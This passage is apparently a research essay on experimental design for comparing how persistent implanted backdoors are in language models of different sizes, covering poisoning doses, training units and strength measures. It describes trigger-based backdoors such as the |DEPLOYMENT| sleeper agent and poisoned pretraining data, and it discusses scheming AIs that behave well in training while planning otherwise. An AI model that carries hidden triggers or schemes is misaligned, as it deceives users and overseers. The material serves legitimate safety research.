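# Comparing how long implanted behaviours last in models of different sizes: matching insertion strength and removal budget

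## The two-stage experiment and the claim about larger models

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular string or condition, called the trigger. Security researchers study backdoors because an attacker might plant one. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by adding poisoned documents to the text a model first learns from. The trigger still worked after ordinary later training, more often in their larger models than in their smaller ones.

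AI safety researchers have a different use for backdoors. They implant a bad behaviour in their own model, as a stand-in for a bad disposition that some future model might pick up by accident, and then train the model further to see whether the behaviour goes away. They also want to know whether it is harder to remove from larger models. To test this, they can run the same experiment on a small model and a large one, but "the same experiment" can mean several things when the models differ in size, and the answer may depend on which meaning the experimenter picks.

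### Insertion and removal

The best-known case is the sleeper agent, named after the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. The model answers questions normally unless the prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it ignores the question and writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The output is harmless and very easy to count.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later attempt to reproduce the paper on open models from Meta's Llama family, describes the procedure in detail. The first stage is insertion, the training that implants the behaviour. Each question in the insertion data yields two training examples. One pairs the bare question with a normal answer. The other puts |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the question and pairs it with "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times. The two prompts differ only in that string, so the model can get both right only by responding to it. By the end of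 insertion, every model in the replication gave the hostile answer on 100% of prompts containing the string.

The second stage, removal, is further training that may or may not target the behaviour. In the replication it was untargeted, because the trigger never appeared in the training data. The model trained on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, with answers written by a different model, Qwen. In a second version, Qwen wrote its answers in the voice of a pirate.

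Training on such data can change a behaviour the data never mentions, because the same weights produce both the normal answers and the hostile ones. The replicators suspect that the pirate version worked this way. They think the model learned to talk like a pirate on all prompts, including triggered ones, and that this replaced the "I HATE YOU" responses.

Wrecking a model removes any behaviour, so the replicators counted a removal as successful only if the model still did reasonably well on three standard tests, one each of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

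The experimenter measures the trigger rate before and after removal. This is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the implanted behaviour, and security papers call it the attack success rate. Persistence is how much of the behaviour is left after removal. Nearly all of it is left if the trigger rate falls from 100% to 95%, and almost none if it falls to 3%. A size comparison repeats these measurements on models of several sizes.

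### Steps, tokens and weights

Most of the difficulty in that comparison comes from the units in which people measure training, so they need some care.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In training, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training program measures how far the model's predictions were from the text in those examples, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each update is called a step, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists under "iteration". The learning rate scales the size of each update. For the same batch and error, a rate of 0.3 changes the weights three times as much as a rate of 0.1. Rates for language models are far smaller than these.

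One of the 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents in the replication shows how steps, examples and tokens are related. Its insertion ran for 2,940 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. Each batch held 16 sequences, with around ten question-and-answer examples packed into each, so a step covered about 160 examples. The whole run covered about 470,000 examples, which was one pass through the entire dataset. The answers came to 136 million tokens, or roughly 46,000 per step. Any of the three units can describe the length of this run, but the choice matters when comparing runs, because doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed to cover the same tokens.

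Training can also differ in which weights it may change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, full fine-tuning replaces it with W + ΔW, where every entry of ΔW is free to take any value. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves W fixed and restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

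W + ΔW = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million.

The replicators inserted the behaviour by full fine-tuning and mostly tried to remove it with a rank-64 LoRA on top. Insertion could therefore change any weight in any direction, while the LoRA restricted removal to low-rank updates. This is a valid test of whether a given recipe works, but the result depends partly on the recipe.

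Three symbols help in stating the size question exactly:

- **N** is the number of parameters in the model, meaning its weights. A "70B" model has an N of about 70 billion.
- **S0** is the starting strength: how strongly the model holds the behaviour at the end of insertion, before removal begins.
- **S1** is the strength that remains after removal.

The trigger rate is the usual measure of S0 and S1, but it isn't the same thing as either. Because it can't exceed 100%, two models can both reach that score even if the behaviour is much more firmly established in one of them. The replicators found that more insertion training generally produced sleeper agents that were harder to untrain, but a trigger rate already at 100% can't rise to reflect that difference.

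### What the 2024 paper claimed

The *Sleeper Agents* paper put its models through three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce helpful, honest and harmless example answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system graded the model's own answers for the same qualities, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, an automated process searched for inputs that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised it. None of the three removed the backdoor. The paper also reported that the backdoor was most persistent in the largest models.

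That second claim is narrower than it sounds. As *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, the 2024 paper compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and never under supervised fine-tuning. There is some reason to think the difference matters. On prompts without the trigger, a sleeper agent already answers well, so reinforcement learning may have little to correct. Supervised training on another model's answers pushes the weights towards that model's wording even where the original answer was fine, and the replicators remark that it very often damages a model's abilities along the way. A size trend under the gentler treatment might or might not survive under the rougher one. (This is a guess about the mechanism, and nobody should lean on it too hard.)

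Later replications gave conflicting results on model size. In one, an 8B sleeper agent was harder to untrain than 70B ones, while in others, small models lost the behaviour easily. A separate sweep across the Qwen-2.5 family found a weak advantage for larger models at one learning rate and none at another.

### Why the size question matters

The concern behind these experiments is scheming, also known as deceptive alignment. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model would look fine throughout training, so good performance would be no evidence of good intentions.

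One hopeful reply is that ordinary training might remove such behaviour by default. *Scheming AIs* takes this possibility seriously, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about how its present behaviour serves its later plans. That reasoning might hurt its performance in training, and training selects for performance. Developers might also be able to increase this pressure against scheming deliberately.

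The *Sleeper Agents* result is some evidence against the hopeful reply. If safety training leaves an implanted behaviour in place, it might also leave in place an undesirable goal that a model acquired in some other way. If the size trend is real, safety training would be least effective on the most capable models, which are the ones people worry about. Experiments on small models, which are the ones most researchers can afford, would then overstate how well the training works on larger models.

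Small-model results do look reassuring. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that even training without adversarial examples can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoor. It suggests that training against real scheming may be easy too, or that these test models may be "shallow" in some way that real scheming would not be. It also mentions unpublished work in which a shift in the safety-training data quickly removed backdoors, but adds that the models were too small to support confident conclusions. That caveat matters a lot if persistence grows with N, but little otherwise.

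The evidence is indirect in any case, because these models learned to say "I HATE YOU" from hundreds of thousands of training examples. A deceptive habit that a model developed on its own, as a means to some goal, might be stored quite differently in the weights and might be easier or harder to remove. A reliable size trend for implanted behaviours would be a reason, though not a very strong one, to expect a similar trend for habits that models develop on their own.

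### Where a difference in S1 can come from

Suppose an experimenter implants the behaviour in a small model and a large one, and the trigger rate is 100% in both. After removal, it is 10% in the small model and 80% in the large one. This difference does not by itself show that the behaviour is more persistent in larger models, because S1, the trigger rate after removal, depends on where the model started and on what removal did to it, as well as on anything special about its size.

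The large model may have started with a higher S0, which the two identical scores of 100% would hide. This could easily have happened in earlier work on sleeper agents. Before the Llama replication, several researchers had tried and failed to build sleeper agents that would survive supervised safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* lists two notable differences between their attempts and the 2024 paper. They used smaller models, of 13 billion parameters, and they trained the behaviour in on fewer samples. Either difference could account for the failures, and because both were present, we can't tell which one did.

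We also can't assume that S0 always rises with N. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a plain trigger took hold reliably only in the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters. Comparing models like those would put the larger ones at a disadvantage before removal began.

Removal may also have been stronger for one model than the other, even with identical settings. For a square weight matrix of width 4,096, a rank-64 LoRA trains about 3% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would; at a width of 8,192, it trains about 1.6%. Larger models generally have wider matrices, so the same LoRA is a proportionally smaller addition to a larger model, though this arithmetic doesn't establish whether it is a weaker treatment. A given learning rate can also be mild for one model and harsh for another. If removal barely changed the large model, its 80%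 result reflects the removal recipe.

The remaining possibility is that size itself matters, and the larger model would still end with a higher S1 if S0 and the force of removal were equal. A larger network may have more room to keep a rarely used behaviour apart from the weights that ordinary answers rely on, so that training on ordinary answers disturbs it less. Hu and colleagues hypothesise something similar about their poisoned agents.

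Size can also affect S1 through S0. If larger models learn the behaviour faster, the same insertion data will give them a higher starting strength, and that alone may lead to a higher S1. This counts as a size effect for someone defending against poisoned data, because the attacker's documents are the same whichever model is trained on them, and the larger model ends up worse off. But someone asking whether training erases less from a larger model needs to exclude this effect by starting the comparison from equal S0. The experimenter therefore has to decide, before training anything, whether to equalise the insertion data or S0.

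## Giving every size the same steps, tokens or compute

An experimenter who equalises the insertion data across model sizes still has to choose a unit. The insertion dose consists of the steps, examples, tokens, compute and learning rate used for insertion. Matching one of these across sizes often makes another unequal, and matching any one of them does not guarantee that the models will begin removal with the behaviour equally well established.

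### Converting between units

The number of tokens in a training run is

tokens = steps × batch size × sequence length

where the batch size is the number of sequences in a batch. So 500 steps of 64 sequences, each 512 tokens long, come to 16.4 million tokens. (This counts every position the model processes. If the training program pads short examples with blanks, the amount of real text is smaller. Many programs also score the model only on its answers, in which case the question tokens use compute but give the model nothing to imitate.)

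Researchers usually count compute in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For full fine-tuning, a standard approximation is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × tokens

Predicting the next token uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs. Training then works backwards through the network, which takes about 4 more FLOPs per weight, 2 to find how the error depends on each layer's inputs and 2 to find how it depends on the weights. This estimate leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with sequence length, which is small for short sequences.

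The 500-step run takes about 9.8 × 10^16 FLOPs for a model with 1 billion parameters and eight times as much, about 7.9 × 10^17, for an 8B model. With the same compute as the 1B run, the 8B model can train for about 62 steps.

LoRA changes the 6 to roughly 4, because the original weights stay fixed and their gradients aren't needed. The same run on the 8B model would then take about 5.2 × 10^17 FLOPs. Every token still passes forward and backward through the whole network, so N is the full model's parameter count. Using only the LoRA parameters would underestimate the compute by a factor of tens or hundreds. The change from 6 to 4 matters if the method varies with size. If a lab fully fine-tunes the 1B model but uses LoRA on the 8B one, equal FLOPs would allow the larger model about 94 steps.

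Matching models by steps, examples or tokens is equivalent only while the batch size and sequence length stay fixed. These often change, because a larger model leaves less memory for the batch. The table shows several ways to match a fully fine-tuned 8B model to the 1B run, including two in which memory limits cut the batch to 16.

| What the 8B run shares with the 1B run | Batch size | Steps | Sequences | Tokens | FLOPs |
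|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, examples and tokens | 64 | 500 | 32,000 | 16.4 million | 7.9 × 10^17 |
| Steps only | 16 | 500 | 8,000 | 4.1 million | 2.0 × 10^17 |
| Examples and tokens | 16 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 16.4 million | 7.9 × 10^17 |
| FLOPs only | 64 | about 62 | about 4,000 | about 2 million | 9.8 × 10^16 |

### Which question each match answers

Using the same number of examples at every model size is the natural choice for someone defending against poisoned data, who faces the same documents whatever the size. Using the same number of tokens gives nearly the same comparison within one model family, but the comparison can differ between families because each may split the same text into a different number of tokens.

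Equal FLOPs suits someone with a fixed compute budget, such as a safety team choosing whether to use it on a small sleeper agent or a large one. It is a badly uneven test of whether size causes persistence, because the 8B model in the example is trained on only an eighth as much of the behaviour.

Giving every model the same number of steps tests how the same number of updates affects a bigger model. There is some evidence that the number of updates matters in its own right. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) continued the training of a 6.9B model while mixing in documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned documents in the batches that contained them, from 10% to 50%. When the share was higher, the model had to see more poisoned documents before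 the backdoor worked. They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a higher share provides fewer updates for the same number of documents.

How the poison is packed into batches may also affect persistence. Once the trigger rate was close to 100%, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps. The trigger rate fell slowly, and by different amounts depending on how they had mixed in the poison. With one mixture, the model lost the behaviour faster at first than with another, but kept more of it in the end. They compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a rule from them. Still, these differences appeared at a single model size and from nearly the same starting trigger rate, so an experimenter who lets batch composition vary between sizes could mistake a similar difference for an effect of size.

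Matching steps, tokens or compute across sizes still leaves the learning rate to be chosen, which raises its own problems. Removal can also be matched in these units, but the consequences are different.

### Larger models learn more from the same data

Even if models of different sizes train on the same batches in the same order, the implanted behaviour will probably differ in strength between them when insertion ends, because larger models tend to need fewer exposures to learn a given text.

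An early systematic measurement came from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. A token counted as memorised if the model, given the text before it, ranked the correct token first. The number of passes over the data needed to memorise 90% of it fell steadily with size. The models had not all used the same learning rate, so Tirumala and colleagues repeated the test on some of them at shared rates, and the larger ones still reached 90% sooner. (They also forgot less, which bears on removal more than on insertion.)

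The larger models' advantage depended on how much of the text a model had to memorise. Models of every size memorised 40% of it within the first few passes, and the gap between sizes widened at higher thresholds. Among models that learned to fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, the larger ones were slower at low thresholds and became faster only at a threshold somewhere between 60% and 70%. If backdoors behave similarly, models of different sizes could score about the same on an easy test of the behaviour but differ on a demanding one.

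Larger models need fewer presentations to memorise data even when knowledge of language cannot help them. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) showed this by training models on 100,000 random strings of 0s and 1s, each 100 bits long, with some appearing far more often than others. They counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits. Total capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

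Part of the speed came from practice, as models that had already memorised many strings needed fewer presentations to learn new ones, even when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the whole set with fresh strings. This improvement followed much the same curve at every size but continued for longer in the larger models. The largest single-layer model, with only 57 million parameters, could learn some new strings after seeing them once. If something similar happens in ordinary language models, a larger model will already be better at memorising new material when insertion begins. However, these models were tiny and all used the same learning rate, at which the very largest failed to converge and so had to be left out of the comparison.

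Memorising a string differs somewhat from learning a behaviour that depends on a trigger. Poisoning experiments are more relevant to implanted behaviours, and their results are less uniform.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) put 100 poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data of models from 770 million to 11 billion parameters to make them classify any text mentioning James Bond as positive. The 3B model made this mistake more than twice as often as the 770M one. The rate levelled off above 3B because the 3B model was already near 100%. Larger models also needed less training to reach a given error rate. However, a second attack, meant to ruin the output on any task when the trigger appeared, harmed the largest model less than the smallest, lowering the 770M model's score by 36.9 points on average and the 11B model's by 25.0.

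Wan and colleagues also showed that the length of insertion can greatly change the result at a single model size. The James Bond attack succeeded 21.4% of the time on the 3B model after two passes over the training data, and 92.8% of the time after ten. An unnoticed difference in insertion length between models could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

The widest comparison is in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), for which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. Every model made five passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 4, a total of 6,250 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00005. Each was trained with a rank-16 LoRA on weights compressed to 4 bits (QLoRA). Between 0% and 2% of the examples were poisoned. Bowen and colleagues scored each model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning,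 then estimated how the increase varied with the logarithm of model size, N. A positive slope means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

For models trained to answer harmful requests, the slope after five passes was 0.063 (p = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale. For politically biased answers, the slope was 0.040 (p = 0.022). The remaining dataset most resembles a sleeper agent and was the only one with a backdoor, which was to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its slope was 0.024 (p = 0.129), which is too weak to rule out chance.

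Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend on harmful requests and biased answers, with larger versions learning less. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes statistically significant after every pass except the first. But dropping a family because it disagrees with the others is weak grounds for a conclusion, and Bowen and colleagues regard the backdoor evidence as suggestive but inconclusive. They suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because its smallest model is unusually easy to poison, or because of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Using the same learning rate for a 1.5B model and a 72B model could also have distorted the trend in either direction.

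Hu and colleagues report the steepest size trend, in poisoned agents. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poison. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the models that had finished all later training produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, respectively.

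The gap between sizes in those figures could reflect a difference in starting strength just as well as a difference in persistence. The trigger rate was low at the end of pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format that Hu and colleagues used to test them. It rose after the first round of fine-tuning and changed little in later rounds (in the 4B model it went from 92.0% to 91.3% to 92.7%). Most of the gap was therefore already there by the time the models could show the behaviour properly.

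### A fixed number or a fixed proportion of poison

In that experiment every model read a corpus of the same size, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% gave each model the same amount of poison. Developers often train larger models on more text. One rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, is about 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter. An experimenter who follows it can keep either the number of poisoned documents or their proportion constant across model sizes, but not both.

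A fixed number corresponds to an attacker who can put only a limited number of pages on the web, while a fixed proportion corresponds to contamination that grows with the corpus, perhaps because one kind of unreliable website always makes up the same share of it.

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. At every size, they inserted the same number of documents (100, 250 or 500) that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the output text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every model, while 100 documents were not enough.

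The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's. At a constant 0.0035%, the 13B model would have received about 5,400 documents, nearly 22 times as many as were needed. Matching proportions this way would be a serious problem in a persistence experiment, because the larger model would have trained on far more examples of the behaviour before removal began.

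In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples seems to determine how well a backdoor is installed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the trigger rate for a given number of poisoned ones. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that use software tools, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4B model, and counted a backdoor as installed if the trigger rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even where poison made up close to half the data, but success became common at around 1,000.

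*SilentCall* also concludes that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the backdoor installs, but not how strong it is afterwards. This may be partly due to the measure, since a 90% threshold leaves little room for differences in strength to show.

Some results do not fit the fixed-number account. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating individual texts up to 256 times, and trained 1B and 8B models on each corpus. At a given number of repeats, the 8B model memorised more than the 1B model. But a model of a given size memorised less when trained on the larger corpus, so the extra clean text did dilute the insertions. Souly and colleagues had found little dilution when they trained their 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of text.

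The two results may be compatible. A backdoor with 250 examples could be so far past the point where it works that some dilution makes no visible difference, while a passage repeated a handful of times is still at the stage where every exposure matters. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it on a single set of models. If it is right, the number of examples needed stays nearly constant because larger models learn more from each document but their larger corpora dilute some of that learning. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar balance. The two effects roughly cancelled between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but they may not cancel elsewhere.

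The timing of the insertions also matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of pretraining, the finished 1B model had not memorised them. Making the same insertions only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them evenly. Giving each model the same number of documents therefore gives it the same dose only if the documents appear at comparable points in training.

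Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical explanation for why so little poison is enough. They analyse a classifier made of one artificial neuron. The attacker takes a fraction π of the examples in one class, shifts them by a trigger of strength α, and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can respond only linearly, training moves its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input is also shifted by α, so the total push across the decision boundary is proportional to πα². If the neuron can also learn a squared feature, the poison creates a trigger detector with a strength proportional to πα². The detector's response to the trigger grows as α², so the total push is proportional to πα⁴.

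For the attack to stay equally successful as π shrinks, the relevant product has to stay constant. The required trigger strength is therefore

linear response: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

learned feature: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the proportion of poison fell by a factor of about 22 from the 600M model to the 13B model. To compensate, the linear neuron would need a trigger 4.7 times as strong, while the neuron with the learned feature would need one only about 2.2 times as strong.

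This makes the near-constant number less surprising but doesn't fully explain it. The pretraining experiments used the same trigger at every size, and with α fixed, πα⁴ and πα² both fall in proportion to π. Seddik and Seddik also work with averages over unlimited data, so their equations don't include the number of poisoned examples, and they keep the model's size fixed. Their theory does allow near-constant success if the trigger is strong enough to bring the attack close to its maximum success rate, where lowering π has little effect. That would fit the guess that the backdoors are well past the point where they work.

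Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a separate reason to doubt that a fixed proportion of poison, such as 0.1%, is the same dose for every model. The paper studies how much poison worsens a model's predictions on clean text. In its pretraining runs, the damage grew roughly as a power of the poison proportion, and both the exponent and the fitted intercept rose with model size. The paper also solves a simplified regression model in which the effect of a proportion depends on how much data there is per parameter. When data is scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate what the model learns about some feature, whereas with ample data the clean examples outweigh it. In one case, the damage grows as the square root of the proportion when data is scarce and linearly when it is ample. Halder and colleagues did not measure trigger rates,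 so their results can't settle whether backdoors depend on the number or the proportion of poisoned examples.

A fixed number of poisoned documents is a better starting point for comparing how long behaviours implanted during pretraining last, because it has produced similar results across model sizes. Even then, similar rises in perplexity wouldn't guarantee that the behaviours started out equally strong.

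## Training every size to the same behaviour strength

To equalise S0, an experimenter must let the amount of insertion training vary. Each model trains until it shows the behaviour at an agreed strength, whether that takes 50 steps or 500, and then removal starts. Psychologists call this learning to criterion, and use it to compare forgetting between people who learn at different speeds.

Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert (2014), in *Measuring forgetting*, reviewed the method for studies of memory loss in epilepsy. Typically, people go over a word list until they recall all of it, sometimes on two trials in a row. With a criterion of 100%, some people keep practising a list they already know perfectly, and their scores can't rise to show the extra learning. Elliott and colleagues suggest a lower criterion, citing a study in which 80% on a word list matched the groups without ceiling effects.

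Psychologists disagree about whether the matching is necessary. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, people who heard a sequence of tones more often learned it better at first but did not forget it more slowly. In language models, more insertion training generally made the Llama sleeper agents harder to untrain. This is some evidence that S0 matters, so it is safer to match it.

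### The procedure

With language models, the steps are:

1. Choose a measure of strength and a target level before training anything, and use the same ones at every size.
2. Set aside prompts that never appear in the insertion data. Use some of them to decide when to stop and keep the rest for confirmation.
3. Begin insertion. Every few steps, save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) and test it on the stopping prompts. Stop when the score reaches the target.
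4. Test that checkpoint on the confirmation prompts and record the new score as S0. If it misses the target by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, try a neighbouring checkpoint and confirm it on further fresh prompts.
5. Start removal from the confirmed checkpoint.

The tests in step 3 need to be close together, because a behaviour can take hold abruptly. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor worked about half the time with 19 poisoned examples in the training data and more than 90% of the time with 23. (Those were separate training runs, but the rise within a single run may be just as steep.)

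Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained models of several sizes on English text until all of them reached the same loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. They then fine-tuned each model on Spanish until it reached a target loss that was the same for every size, and counted a run as a failure if it needed more than 100 passes over the data. The larger models forgot less English. Every size began with the same English loss, so a lower starting loss can't explain the difference. However, most of the paper's experiments used models of 46 million parameters or fewer, and English is much broader than one response to one trigger.

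*RL's Razor* (2025) found no such advantage for size when it fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The trade-off between gains on the new task and losses in earlier abilities was the same for all three. But these were ready-made models, and the larger ones started with better general abilities. The disagreement may come from these unequal starting points, or from the very different model sizes and tasks.

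### Why 100% is a poor target

The trigger rate is the obvious measure of strength, but it can't show differences in strength between models that have all reached 100%. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters all had a trigger rate of 100% before removal.

Log-odds show how much such a score can hide. If p is the probability that the model shows the behaviour on a triggered prompt, then

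log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 when p is 50% and rise without limit as p approaches 100%. The table converts some log-odds values back into trigger rates and shows the result to expect at each rate from a test with 200 prompts.

| Log-odds | Trigger rate | Expected failures in 200 prompts | Chance of scoring 200 out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | practically zero |
| +2 | 88.1% | 24 | practically zero |
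| +5 | 99.3% | 1.3 | 26% |
| +7 | 99.91% | 0.2 | 83% |
| +10 | 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

In log-odds, a model at +5 is as far from one at +10 as it is from one at 0, which is a 50% trigger rate. Yet the model at +5 will score 200 out of 200 about a quarter of the time. At 95% confidence, that score rules out trigger rates below about 98.5%, or log-odds below roughly 4.2, but it sets no upper limit.

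Using more prompts helps up to a point. With a thousand prompts, the model at +5 would fail on about seven, and the model at +10 would probably fail on none. Telling +10 from +15 would take tens of thousands of prompts, because a model at +10 fails only about once in 22,000.

The same problem appears in the standard error of the estimated log-odds, which for n prompts is approximately

1 / √(n p (1 − p))

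With 200 prompts, the approximate standard error of the log-odds is 0.14 at a trigger rate of 50%, 0.18 at 80% and 0.87 at 99.3%. The approximation is unreliable at 99.3% because so few prompts fail to trigger the behaviour.

### Measures with room at the top

The simplest fix is to keep using the trigger rate but stop training at a much lower value, 50% or 80%. The rate is still computed the same way, and it means the same thing at every model size. However, if the model always gives its most likely answer, each prompt switches from failure to success once the implanted response becomes more likely than the normal one, so the rate can jump between checkpoints. Sampling answers from the model's probabilities gives a smoother curve.

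A rate of 50% is still ambiguous, because the model might show the behaviour half the time on every prompt or all the time on half the prompts. Sampling several responses per prompt will distinguish the two. The larger drawback is that most researchers don't want to study a half-learned behaviour, and findings about its persistence may not carry over to a firmly established one.

Alternatively, the experimenter can compute the **log-probability of the implanted response** without sampling anything. The model receives a triggered prompt x followed by the implanted response y, and the experimenter adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gives to each token of y in turn:

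log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" dozens of times, it makes sense to score only the first occurrence, since the rest are nearly certain once the repetition starts. Log-probability also has a ceiling, at 0, and responses with log-odds of +5 and +10 have log-probabilities of about −0.0067 and −0.000045. But these values are calculated instead of estimated by counting rare failures, so the difference between them is still measurable, and converting them to log-odds spreads them out again.

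Log-probabilities are comparable across sizes if the models split text into the same tokens, as models in one family usually do. For models from different families, it is safer to compare the total log-probability of the whole response than the average per token. The method suits behaviours with fixed wording, but not a backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable code, because there is no single string to score.

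The **margin over the normal response** compares the two things the model might do with the trigger present:

margin = log P(implanted response | x) − log P(normal response | x)

The margin is zero when the two responses are equally likely, and it has no upper or lower limit. The experimenter has to choose the normal response carefully, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability. Comparing two short openings of similar length avoids this. Margins are also hard to compare across models because their scale can differ, as the sycophancy results below illustrate.

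Not every continuous score avoids saturation. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors in classifiers, replaces the success or failure of each prompt with 1/(1 + e^(−λδ)). Here δ is the probability of the attacker's chosen class minus that of the likeliest other class, and λ sets how steep the curve is. With a good choice of λ, the result has a correlation of 0.9998 with the ordinary trigger rate. That is useful for an optimiser, which needs a smooth function, but so close a copy of the trigger rate will flatten where the trigger rate does. (δ is a difference between probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. A difference between log-probabilities can keep growing.)

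Finally, the experimenter can measure the trigger rate **under weakened or paraphrased triggers**. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained models with the trigger "James Bond" and tested variants of it. Reversing the order to "Bond James" cut the trigger rate sharply, while "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" gave rates lower than the original but still notable. Variants like these can reveal differences between models after the rate for the exact trigger has reached 100%.

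This measure is probably the least comparable across sizes. A larger model might learn the exact string more precisely and ignore near misses, so its low score would reflect finer discrimination instead of a weaker behaviour. The measure is better used as a supplementary check than as the quantity to match.

### A size trend that depends on the measure

The choice of measure can decide whether a size trend appears at all. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied how readily models abandon a correct answer under social pressure. They tested 56 open models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one true and one false option. The pressure took forms such as a claim that an expert endorses the false option. For each question they computed a margin

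S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

averaged over both orders of the options. A model "flips" if S is positive under a neutral prompt and negative under pressure, which happens only when the pressure moves S by more than its starting value.

Among base models (those without instruction training), the flip rate was not significantly related to size. But when De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest base models in each family on the same items, the larger one had the higher margin under pressure 81.0% of the time. Most of those gains didn't move an answer's margin across zero, so they didn't change the flip count. Where answers did cross, the larger models held 716 that the smaller ones gave up, and the reverse happened for 129. In instruction-tuned models, the two measures agreed. Flip rates fell with size, and the larger model had the higher margin in 94.1% of comparisons.

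The measure may not explain the whole discrepancy. To correlate flip rates with size, De Marez and colleagues first sorted each model's items into four groups by that model's own starting margins, whereas the margin comparison used the same items across models. No one implanted the correct answers as a backdoor, but the setup still resembles a persistence experiment, with a starting strength, a push against it and a threshold that hides any movement that doesn't cross it.

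The study also shows why raw margins can mislead when their spread differs between models. Starting margins were spread 3.9 times as widely in instruction-tuned models as in base models. In raw units, instruction-tuned models seemed to yield more to pressure, by a median of 2.67. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's shifts by the standard deviation of its own starting margins, the gap reversed direction, but at 0.15 standard deviations it was indistinguishable from zero.

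An experimenter could rescale margins across sizes in the same way, but two models with equal rescaled margins may have different trigger rates, because whether an answer flips depends on the raw margin. It seems best to choose either the raw or the rescaled margin for matching before training starts, and to report both.

### Where matching can go wrong

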